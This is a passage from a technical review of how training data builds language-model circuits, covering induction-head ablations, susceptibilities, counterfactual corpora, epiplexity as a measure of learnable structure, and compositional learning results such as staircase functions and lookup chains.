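Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed at any size. The billion-weight model trained on natural text did best on simple tasks that a model has to infer from examples in the prompt, such as capitalising a word or naming the next item. The researchers then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer (one head per layer at these sizes) and compared this with removing the same number of random heads.

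| Model size and training text | Accuracy change without top induction heads | Accuracy change without random heads | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion, natural only | −22.6% | +17.0% | 21.8 |
| 0.13 billion, with copying | −4.9% | +7.3% | 25.8 |
| 0.5 billion, natural only | −14.6% | −4.2% | 16.0 |
| 0.5 billion, with copying | −10.3% | +3.8% | 17.9 |
| 1 billion, natural only | −19.5% | −4.0% | 14.1 |
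| 1 billion, with copying | −14.5% | −2.6% | 14.9 |

The accuracy changes are relative to the intact model on the prompt tasks, and perplexity measures prediction error on ordinary text. At every size, removing induction heads hurt the natural-text model more. Sabry and Belz suggest that the copying exercises train several heads that can stand in for one another, so none is essential. The smaller differences in the table may be noise, since removing random heads from the smallest natural-text model *raised* its accuracy by 17%.

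The exercises made models of every size worse at predicting ordinary text, although the effect was smaller in larger models. The exercises replaced some natural text, which may explain part of the decline. The text that Chen and colleagues added did not measurably harm general language modelling, but they added it during a short period rather than throughout training.

Sabry and Belz also tried exercises in which the second half ran backwards, so that "a b c" was followed by "c b a". The highest backward-copying score was only about 0.04, and it came from a model trained on the forward exercises. Strong backward-copying heads didn't appear even when the training data directly rewarded them. One possible reason is that attention can't use later tokens. When the network processes "b" in "a b c", it has no access to "c", so it can't label the position of "b" as "comes before c". An induction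 circuit relies on the opposite label, "comes after b", which the network can attach to the position of "c" because "b" came earlier.

### How components respond to a change in the data

Influence methods start with a component already chosen. Susceptibilities measure how every component responds to a slight change in the mix of training data, so they can also reveal components that work together. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) borrowed the idea from physics, where a material's susceptibility is its response to a weak external field.

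Suppose a fraction $h$ of the training data $q$ is replaced with some other text $q'$, such as computer code:

$$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'.$$

For a component $C$, such as an attention head, let $\phi_C$ be the amount by which the model's overall loss rises when only that component's weights move away from their trained values. Its average $\langle\phi_C\rangle$ covers many nearby settings of the weights and favours those with low loss. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes with the data mix:

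$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle \phi_C\rangle\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ L' - L\big].$$

$L'$ is the loss on the new text, $L$ is the loss on the original mix, and $n\beta$ sets how strongly the average favours low loss. The method is practical because researchers can estimate the right-hand side from the model trained on the original mix, without retraining it on the new one. They use a noisy form of gradient descent to sample weights near the trained ones, record $\phi_C$ and the two losses for each sample, and calculate how they vary together.

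Replacing $L'$ with the loss on a single token gives a susceptibility for that token in its context. Suppose changes to a head that make the model worse overall also make the token "c" less likely after "a b c a b". Then the head was probably helping to predict "c", and its susceptibility for that token is negative once the head's average is subtracted. A positive value suggests the head makes the token less likely. An influence function is the special case in which the change to the data is one extra example and the measured quantity is the loss on one test example.

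Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a small two-layer transformer, then looked for the main patterns across tokens and heads. The strongest pattern, which all the heads shared, distinguished the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in four separately trained models. A circuit can therefore be important to the model even if it accounts for very little of the variation.

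Earlier work had identified the induction heads in these models, so finding them again was mainly a test of the method. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used susceptibilities to look for structure nobody had described. They gave each token a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and drew a map in which tokens with similar lists lie close together. The map changed shape as they repeated this during training.

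Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit formed, tokens that continue repeated patterns moved away from the rest and the map grew thicker. Spaces formed a separate fin, and tokens further out along it tended to have more spaces before them, sometimes hundreds. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to distinguish and count spaces, probably using many heads at once, but couldn't explain how. The map looked similar in all four models, although different heads were responsible in each. Because the map is two-dimensional, it can distort distances, and the fin is probably prominent partly because the tokenizer often treats each space as a separate token.

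*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied the method to 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found clusters for hundreds of patterns, including the starts of sentences, mathematical notation and code. Pythia-14M is tiny by current standards. The method also requires separate sampling for each component, so studying large models takes a lot of compute.

### Removing a construction before training

Researchers make a counterfactual corpus by removing one kind of sentence from the training text. They then train a new model on it and test whether the model still learns a given rule. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied the English construction in "a beautiful five days", which is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They found only 2,448 cases of it among 11.5 million utterances in a training set of 100 million words.

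The researchers tested models on new examples of the construction. To count as correct, a model had to prefer the normal version, such as "a beautiful five days", to each of four damaged ones, such as "a five beautiful days" or "beautiful five days". Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% right. The researchers also trained models on the corpus without any of its 2,448 examples of the construction, repeating other sentences to keep the amount of text the same. Those models still got 47% right.

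The search could have missed a few cases, but a separate test, in which the researchers replaced 300 cases with impossible word orders, suggested that a few would make little difference. Misra and Mahowald also tested whether models would learn an unnatural construction just as well. They replaced every case they had found with an impossible word order, like "five beautiful a days", and trained models on the altered text. These models scored only 37% on the order they had seen, while models that had never seen the natural order scored 47% on it. Something else in English must therefore support the natural order.

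To find out what, they also removed related phrases, such as "a few days", where "a" comes before a plural noun, and "five miles is a long way", where a plural amount takes a singular verb. This made the unseen construction about 36.5% less likely on average. Removing a large random part of the corpus had much less effect. Phrases such as "the usual forty dollars" look similar to the construction but mattered very little. When the models did see the original construction, they depended less on the related phrases.

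Studies of other constructions also find that models often learn them without direct examples. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) removed a wide range of grammatical constructions from the training data, one at a time, and found that transformers and older recurrent networks usually lost little accuracy. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found no consistent effect of direct examples in either kind of network. It also warns that such experiments can be misleading, because sentences that directly demonstrate the rule for forming questions tend to be complex, and removing them leaves a simpler corpus that may be easier to learn from in other ways.

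In these experiments, researchers have to guess which indirect examples might matter. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to find candidates instead. They trained small transformers on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical rules. For each rule, they used pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". They scored every training sentence by how much it supported the correct version, set aside direct examples of the rule, and took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus.

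Retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This held for all 15 rules and all five random starting points, with a typical extra loss of about 12 percentage points. For the five rules with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 indirect sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 direct ones. For most rules, the model therefore seems to learn from a lot of text that never shows the rule directly.

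The influential training sentences often had part of a rule's structure. For the example about adults who left Victoria, one was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", in which the pronoun agrees with the subject but no clause separates them. Rules of the same type also had more of these sentences in common than rules of different types.

The largest drops generally came from rules the models had barely learned. On one kind of question, the original models were right only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. Dai and colleagues also relied on automatic filters to set direct examples aside, and the filters may have missed some.

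None of these grammatical experiments examined which heads or neurons carried out the rule, and the sentences that support a behaviour may not all support the same circuit. Aoyama and colleagues linked the text to a circuit in their experiments with repeated pairs by changing the text and then measuring the induction heads.

### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
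|---|---|---|
| Ranking examples by influence | Which examples probably pushed a component or behaviour in a given direction | Whether it would have formed without them |
| Deleting a ranked group and retraining, with a matched control | That the group changed how soon or how well the model learned | Which examples in the group mattered |
| Counterfactual corpus | Whether a model needs a kind of text that someone thought to remove | Which of the remaining text it learned from |
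| Susceptibilities | Which components respond to which patterns at one point in training | Which text built those components earlier |
| Removing a component from a trained model | Whether the model's answers depend on it | Where it came from |

Redundant data is especially hard for influence functions. If a thousand manuals in a corpus all teach the same pattern, deleting all of them could remove the circuit even though deleting any one might change nothing. Scores calculated one example at a time can miss this combined effect. The formula behind the scores also assumes that training has reached a well-behaved minimum, which doesn't happen in large networks. As Dai and colleagues note, even a successful retraining experiment doesn't show that the scores predict the size of the effect.

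Retraining is the best check, but it takes a lot of computing time. Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 GPU hours to train 270 models with 67 million weights each. Chen and colleagues also ranked examples for the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2. The top results included word lists, tables of monthly figures and simple repetition. They didn't retrain that model, so nobody has tested whether those examples made its induction heads form sooner.

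## How much learnable structure does a dataset hold?

Researchers can trace a circuit back to its training examples only if they have a trained network that contains it. Someone choosing between two datasets has no such network yet, and may first want to know how much a network could learn from each. Information theory has two well-known measures of the information in a file, but neither measures how much a network could learn from it.

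### Why entropy and Kolmogorov complexity fall short

Suppose three files each hold a million bits. The first records coin flips, the second repeats "01", and the third is English text. A learner could learn a lot from the text and almost nothing from the other two.

Shannon entropy is the average number of bits that the best possible code needs to record an outcome:

$$H(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

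Shannon entropy is a million bits for the million fair coin flips, zero for the repeating string, and somewhere in between for the text. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a particular string, gives the same ranking. Both measures put the coin flips first because they count unpredictable detail together with structure.

One possible fix is to measure the length of the shortest program for the *source* of a string instead of the string itself. A program that flips coins is tiny, so coin flips count as having little structure. But if the program's running time is unlimited, rich sources look simple too. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* gives the example of all the theorems that the proof checker Lean accepts. A short program can list every possible string and keep the ones that pass, so by this measure mathematics has almost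 no structure. Yet that program would be far too slow to help anyone predict the next line of a proof.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, address this by limiting how long the program can run. They look for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data:

$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\Big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big]\Big\}.$$

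Here $X$ is the whole dataset, $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that can generate such data and calculate its probability within $T$ steps. The epiplexity $S_T(X)$ is the length of the selected program. The time-bounded entropy $H_T(X)$ is the number of bits needed to encode the data using that program.

An invented example shows how the two terms trade off for the file of English text.

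| What the program contains | Program length | Bits to record the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but coin flips | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Common words and some grammar | 50,000 | 400,000 | 450,000 |
| The same, plus many whole sentences | 500,000 | 350,000 | 850,000 |

The second program has the smallest total, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 400,000 bits. For the file of coin flips, the first program would have the smallest total, so there would be high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The repeating string has very little of either.

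Both quantities depend on the time limit as well as the data. With more time, epiplexity usually rises and time-bounded entropy falls, because larger models become practical. Epiplexity also tends to grow with the size of the dataset, since a longer program can save enough bits across more data to offset its extra length.

Little has been proved about how much epiplexity real data has. Finzi and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its length, but the base-2 logarithm of a billion is only about 30. The evidence that text contains far more comes from measurements, which can overstate the true value because there may be a shorter program that nobody has found.

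### Structure that is present but out of reach

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed of, say, 256 bits into a million bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines everything. Finzi and colleagues proved that the result is very different for a learner whose computing time can grow only polynomially (as a fixed power of the length of the data). If a generator $G$ stretches a seed $U_k$ of $k$ bits to $n$ bits, then

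$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon(k) < H_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le n + c, \qquad S_{\text{Poly}}(G(U_k)) \le c + n\varepsilon(k).$$

In these formulas, $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(k)$ is the tiny advantage that an efficient test could have over guessing. The output therefore has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity.

Suppose a fast program gave the generator's outputs noticeably higher probabilities than coin flips would. Probabilities add up to one, so only a small share of all strings can have such high values. Checking whether a string is one of them would quickly distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings, and no fast test can do that. The entropy must therefore be close to $n$. Treating the output as coin flips already gives a total description of about $n$ bits, so the program in the shortest description can't be much longer than the coin-flip program.

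A dataset can therefore have a complete and very short explanation that is no use to a learner with limited time. But the theorem assumes a random seed. If the seed is fixed, a short, fast program can store it and predict every bit. The formal definition then treats the data as almost fully predictable, although finding the seed would mean breaking the cryptography. The definition limits how long the program can run, but not how long it takes to find the program. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) similarly calls epiplexity a static quantity that describes the available structure, not what a learner acquires in practice.

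### Estimating epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the programs. They measure the training process, because counting the bits in a network's weights would greatly overstate what the network has learned. For example, a huge network trained on ten sentences still has billions of weights.

Imagine a sender and a receiver with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first token using a code based on the network's predictions, which takes $\log_2 1/p$ bits if the network gave that token probability $p$. Both then train their networks on the token in exactly the same way and move on to the next. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network, and the total number of bits sent is the area under the loss curve. Subtracting the bits that the *final* network would need to encode the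 same data leaves an estimate for the network alone:

$$|P| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\Big(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is a token, $P_i$ is the network just before it trains on that token, and $P_M$ is the final network. On a graph, this is roughly the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. The table gives the estimate for four invented curves, with the loss in bits per token.

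| Loss over a million tokens | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|
| Stays at 8 | 0 |
| Falls in a straight line from 8 to 3 over the first 1,000 tokens, then stays at 3 | 2,500 bits |
| Falls in a straight line from 8 to 3 over all million tokens | 2.5 million bits |
| Stays at 8 for 900,000 tokens, then drops at once to 3 | 4.5 million bits |

The third curve encloses a triangle with an area of half of 5 × 1,000,000, or 2,500,000. Random data typically produces a flat curve, and a simple pattern a quick drop. The last three curves end at the same loss, so the final loss alone can't show how much the network learned along the way.

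The last curve shows a weakness of the estimate. The network might have learned just one small mechanism very late, but the estimate counts the whole delay as structure. This could matter in practice because induction heads also form abruptly after a delay.

Finzi and colleagues describe the estimate as heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't give an upper bound on the difference, and because the identity behind the subtraction doesn't hold when computing time is limited. The method also needs fresh data, since on a second pass over the same text the loss can fall just because the network has memorised it.

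### A stricter estimate with a teacher and a student

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more rigorous method that uses two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher trains on real data, while the student trains only on samples that it generates and the teacher selects. At each step, the student's current predictions and a shared random seed define a numbered list of candidate samples. A selection rule accepts one candidate so that the accepted samples follow the teacher's probabilities, and the method records only that candidate's number. Anyone with the untrained student and the recorded numbers can repeat the training exactly, without the teacher or the real data, so the recorded numbers completely describe the trained student.

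The number of bits recorded at each step is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's predictions $Q_t$ and the student's predictions $P_t$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t) = \sum_x Q_t(x)\log_2\frac{Q_t(x)}{P_t(x)}.$$

Suppose the student assigns two possible tokens probabilities of 50% each, while the teacher assigns them 75% and 25%. The divergence is about 0.19 bits, whereas recording a token using the student's predictions would take a full bit. If the two networks' predictions match, the divergence is zero. Coin flips therefore add almost nothing, because the teacher never learns anything about them that the student hasn't. A long plateau in the loss also adds little.

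Finzi and colleagues found that this method is typically 2 to 10 times slower than ordinary training. The loss-curve method usually gave an estimate several times larger, but the two methods mostly ranked datasets in a similar order. With five billion tokens of each kind of data, Qiu and colleagues found very little learnable structure in random or repeating strings, much more in images, and the most in text.

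The stricter estimate still has limits. It never decreases, so it includes anything the student learned and later forgot. It also depends on the network. Larger models in these experiments needed fewer bits to reach the same loss.

### Simple computations can create learnable structure

In classical information theory, applying a fixed procedure to data can't add information to it, but Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to show that such a procedure can increase epiplexity. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so eight binary digits define the rule.

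| Old left, centre and right cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell, rule 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New centre cell, rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New centre cell, rule 54 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers ran each rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained transformers to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 only shifts the row and flips its values, so the loss fell quickly and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, the loss barely fell, so entropy was high and epiplexity was almost zero. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the researchers used more compute, and epiplexity was high. Rules 30 and 54 differ in only two of their eight digits, so the length of a rule is a poor predictor of how much a network can learn from its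 output.

The structure in simulated data is new only to a learner that sees the data without the rule that generated it. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner also receives the simulator's code.

More computation doesn't guarantee more structure. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) measured epiplexity in a system where language models invent problems and train on solving them, and found that it fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of growing steadily. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that such a closed loop can't add information on its own. The automaton experiments don't contradict that claim, since their rules came from outside the learner.

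### When a learner needs more than the rule

Conway's Game of Life shows how a limited learner can acquire more structure than there is in the process that produced its data. On the game's grid, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. These rules produce stable blocks, blinking patterns, and gliders that travel across the grid.

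A learner with enough time can predict the grid a thousand steps ahead by applying the rule a thousand times, which takes only a short program. If it has less time, it has to find shortcuts, such as recognising a glider, working out where it will be later, and learning what happens when it hits a block. A catalogue of patterns and collisions is much longer than the rule, so the epiplexity is higher for the learner with less time.

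Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect, but they tested the idea with rule 54. Some transformers predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out 16 stages of the calculation first. With little compute, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as compute increased. Past a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers think the step-by-step models had learned the rule, while the direct models had learned about gliders and collisions. They inferred this from the losses and description lengths, without looking for gliders inside the networks.

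Another experiment involved an ability closely related to induction. Each example began with a table showing how likely each of eight symbols was to follow any given symbol, then continued with a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the table. The researchers hid the entries for some symbols, so a network had to estimate them from what had followed those symbols earlier in the sequence. The program that generated the sequences had the full table and only needed to look up probabilities. The networks' losses suggest that they learned to use the visible entries first and to estimate the hidden ones later. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden than when all or none of it was, since only a partly hidden table required both methods.

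Human writing can have the same asymmetry. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a murder mystery that eventually names the culprit. The author may have chosen the murderer before adding the clues, but a model has to reason from the clues to predict the name.

An element can therefore be implicitly "in the data" even if the source of the data never used it. For example, gliders aren't part of the Game of Life's rule, and the program that generated the symbol sequences never estimated a probability from earlier symbols. Whether the data encodes such an element also depends on the learner, because a learner with enough compute to run the rule gains nothing from recognising gliders.

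### Data order, text and images

The order of the same data can change how much a network learns from it. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final board, which a model can work out by following the moves. The other gave the final board first, so the model had to predict which moves could have led to it. The board-first format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, although the difference disappeared when they used little compute.

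Finzi and colleagues then fine-tuned models on two new tasks. Both models did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the board-first model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. They attribute this to a richer representation of the board. The format may also have helped, because the judging task gave the board first, as that model's training data had. The puzzles used sequences of moves, which should have been closer to the other model's training data, but that model had no advantage on them.

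One comparison used five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with a compute budget of about $6\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most total information, but more than 99% of it was random detail, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Even in text, epiplexity was only a small fraction of the total information.

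Finzi and colleagues also derived a formula for much larger datasets from published scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. With unlimited compute and a dataset of $\mathcal{D}$ tokens, the loss-curve estimate approaches

$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,\mathcal{D}^{1-\beta},$$

where $\beta$ and $D_0$ describe how quickly more data lowers the loss. For a trillion tokens, their values give about 90 billion bits for text and 5 billion for images of 32 by 32 pixels. If a separate program first turns the images into tokens that stand for larger visual patterns, the figure rises to about 14 billion. The comparison therefore depends partly on how people divide the data into tokens, and a token of text isn't equivalent to a pixel.

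### Does higher epiplexity help with later tasks?

If networks reuse what they learn, data with more structure might prepare them better for tasks they haven't seen. To support this idea, Finzi and colleagues reanalysed ADO, a method that favours whichever parts of a training corpus are lowering the loss fastest. Compared with ordinary sampling, ADO selected data with higher epiplexity and produced a model that did better on other tasks. But ADO wasn't designed to test this idea, and choosing data by how fast it lowers the loss is likely to increase the area under the loss curve anyway.

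Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) called the hypothesis largely untested in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a follow-up that shares some authors with the original work. They trained a separate model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, including Wikipedia and computer code. Epiplexity correlated strongly (0.88) with average accuracy on seven tasks, but five data points are weak evidence.

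They also found a problem with using the Pile to compare selection methods. A small model trained only on the Pile's largest part, general web text, did better than one trained on ADO's selection, so they switched to a more balanced corpus to test EpiSelect, a method that chooses data expected to add the most epiplexity. EpiSelect has to predict this during training because, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes, neither of the usual estimates provides a low-compute signal for each batch.

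| Model size | Ordinary sampling | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion weights | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The table shows average accuracy on ten tasks. EpiSelect and ADO were effectively tied for the smaller model, and EpiSelect was half a percentage point ahead for the larger one. Both methods respond to falling losses, so these results don't show that epiplexity is a better guide than other measures of learning progress.

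Su and colleagues also trained a copy of GPT-2 to write text that would raise a second copy's epiplexity. Training on this text raised the second copy's average score on a set of language tasks from 73.9 to 76.7. But text from an unmodified GPT-2 raised it to 76.0, so most of the gain didn't depend on epiplexity.

A developer who knows the later task can instead judge data by its effect on that task. In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates artificial training data. They trained a small network on each version's data, fine-tuned a copy on the target task, and kept the new version only if the copy performed at least as well as the best so far. Scoring each program requires training a network, so each search covers only about ten programs.

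### What the number leaves out

Epiplexity measures how much structure a dataset holds, but not what that structure is. Two datasets could each have an epiplexity of 2.5 million bits, mostly from grammar in one and from chess positions in the other. Finding out which parts a network built still requires tracing its components. A network that starts from trained weights may also have less left to learn from the same data.

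Finzi and colleagues emphasise that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task, because the task may need something else. For example, the bracket language in Fittschen and colleagues' experiment has rules that a network can learn, but training on it produced no induction heads.

A small amount of structure can also be very useful. Random token sequences, each written twice, have low epiplexity because a short copying program captures all their structure. Someone choosing data by epiplexity alone would probably reject them, even though training on them directly rewards the induction circuit.

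## Do networks build new circuits out of older ones?

Learning a simple pattern, such as a repeated random sequence, may also help a network learn other circuits later. The induction head, for example, builds on the previous-token head. If other circuits form in the same way, a dataset has to reward the parts as well as the finished circuit.

### Finding six bits out of 100

Suppose every input is a string of 100 random bits, and the answer is the parity of six of them, meaning whether they contain an odd number of ones. There are 1,192,052,400 ways to choose six bits from 100. As in the earlier example with 20 bits, getting most of the set right doesn't help, so testing one set at a time gives no hint of which bits are right until the search reaches the correct set.

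Now add some easier examples. In some, the answer depends on only two of the six bits. In others it depends on those two and a third, and so on up to all six. A search can find the pair first, among 4,950 possible pairs, and then try the remaining bits one by one for each new place:

$$4{,}950 + 98 + 97 + 96 + 95 = 5{,}336.$$

That is at most 5,336 candidates, over 220,000 times fewer than before. The final problem is the same, but the data now provides a training signal for every stage leading to it.

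The example illustrates search but doesn't describe gradient descent. Showing that gradient descent also benefits from intermediate stages takes a separate argument, which theorists have worked out for simple networks.

### Staircase functions

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, write each bit as +1 or −1, so that multiplying several bits gives their parity. They compare two functions of the same three bits, hidden among $d$ bits in total:

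$$h_1 = z_1z_2z_3, \qquad h_2 = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3.$$

The difference shows up in the first steps of training. A hidden neuron applies a curved function $\sigma$ to a weighted sum of the input bits. At the start, the push on the weight for bit $x_j$ is proportional to the average of

$$y\,x_j\,\sigma'(w\cdot x),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the curve. If the weights $w$ start at zero, the slope is the same for every input, so only the average of $y\,x_j$ matters. For $h_2$, this average is 1 for the first bit and 0 for all the others, and the weight on $z_1$ grows. The slope then varies with $z_1$, which brings the average of $y\,z_1z_2$ into the push on the second weight. That average is also 1, so the second weight starts to grow, and the third follows in the same way. For $h_1$, all the initial averages are zero and no weight moves.

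A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The function $z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ qualifies, because all four bits appear alone before they appear together. The function $z_1+z_1z_2z_3$ doesn't, because its second term adds two new bits.

Abbe and colleagues proved that very wide two-layer networks can learn almost any function with this property from a number of examples proportional to $d$. The exceptions are some unusually symmetric functions. The networks can't learn functions without the property from that many examples, but they may learn them from more, so the theorem doesn't limit what networks can eventually learn.

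The search for six bits isn't quite a merged staircase, because the first pair introduces two bits at once. If the data also rewarded one of those bits alone, the search would need at most 585 candidates.

### Chains of lookups

A parity is a single formula, but many useful computations are chains in which each step uses the result of the one before. For example, a prompt might state that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then ask when John plays. The answer combines both statements with the fact, not given in the prompt, that quarterbacks play football.

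Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied an abstract version. The model starts with one of $N$ items and looks it up in a series of tables, each of which rearranges the items. Half the tables, $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$, are in the prompt and change every time. The other half, $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$, are fixed, and the model has to learn them:

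$$f(\sigma, x) = \sigma_k(\pi_k(\cdots\sigma_1(\pi_1(x)))).$$

When $k$ is a power of two, a transformer can do this with $\log_2 k + 1$ layers, so four layers are enough for $k = 8$. The first layer does one learned lookup and one prompt lookup at every position. Each later layer joins two neighbouring stretches of the chain, so for $k = 8$ the stretches grow to two, four and then eight pairs of lookups. Joining works much like induction, because one position looks up a result that an earlier layer stored at another.

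Training won't necessarily find such a network. Wang and colleagues proved that if the data contains only full-length chains, the number of examples or the amount of computation must grow exponentially with $k$. The difficulty is similar to that of parity, since a model that has learned seven of eight hidden tables and nothing about the eighth still has to guess. The proof covers learners that work from averages over the data, a common stand-in for gradient descent.

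Adding shorter chains removes the exponential growth. With chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $k$, the number of examples gradient descent needs grows only polynomially with $N$ and $k$. This works whether the chains come in order of difficulty or mixed together. The mixed case is more relevant to language models, since most training text isn't sorted from easy to hard. The proofs use attention-only transformers that receive the tables in a specially designed encoding, so they don't establish how much easy text a language model would need.

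These results help support the weakest premise in the argument for learning from data, that partial versions of an element already lower the loss. Whether a partial version does so depends on the rest of the dataset. One that handles only half a chain doesn't help on full-length chains, but it lowers the loss if the dataset also contains shorter chains, which it can solve.

### Skills that need broader data

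In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found a strong version of this effect in trained networks. They gave small networks 64 random bits and four control bits, and assigned each control bit its own set of four random bits. When only one control bit was on, the answer was the parity of its set. When all four were on, the answer was the parity of all 16 bits in those sets. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

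Forty networks with two hidden layers were trained on the four small tasks and the combined task together. Within two billion examples, 27 of them learned the combined task, typically after fewer than 200 million. Another 40 were trained on the combined task alone, and none learned it, even though their training could include five times as many examples of it.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. In support of this, networks with a single hidden layer learned the combined task less often (19 out of 40) and much more slowly. But the small tasks helped those networks too, even though they have no second hidden layer to combine the small parities. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something else, perhaps that the network learns from the small tasks which 16 bits matter.

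The networks also didn't contain cleanly separable parts. In a related experiment, the researchers trained networks on two unrelated combined tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one task recoverable. Some of the pruned networks could still partly recover the other task, and the amount of overlap varied with the random starting weights. Prerequisites can therefore make a skill learnable without leaving an identifiable component in the network.

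Michaud and colleagues describe the task as fairly contrived. They observe that many narrow systems learn well from narrow data, and that a self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text.

### When facts come after their implications

Language models sometimes draw conclusions from facts they learn in training. After training on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model may correctly say that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese, although no training sentence connects John Doe with Japanese. In *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt call the components that make this possible "extractive structures". Some of these components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components turn the question into activations that retrieve the fact, and downstream components turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese".

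They hypothesise that these structures form when a model trains on an implication of a fact it has already learned. The gradient can then strengthen a route from the stored fact to the answer. If the implication comes first, the model has no stored fact to retrieve and can only memorise the implication separately.

To test this, they invented two relations. "Dax" linked a person to a city, and "wug" linked a person to an animal. Each of 20 cities had its own animal, so if John Doe dax Tokyo, then John Doe wug the tiger. They trained OLMo-7B on the cities (facts) and animals (implications) of 80 people, using three different orders. Then they taught each resulting model the cities of 20 new people and tested whether it could name their animals.

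The model learned the training sentences in all three orders. But it could name the new people's animals only when the facts came before their implications or were mixed in with them, not when all the facts came afterward. Two models can therefore score equally well on their training data even though only one has a mechanism for using new facts.

Feng and colleagues then tried to move this machinery from one model to another. They took the weights of a model trained on the facts and then the implications, and subtracted the weights of a model trained on the facts alone. The difference should contain the route from cities to animals. They added it to a third model, which had learned a different assignment of people to cities:

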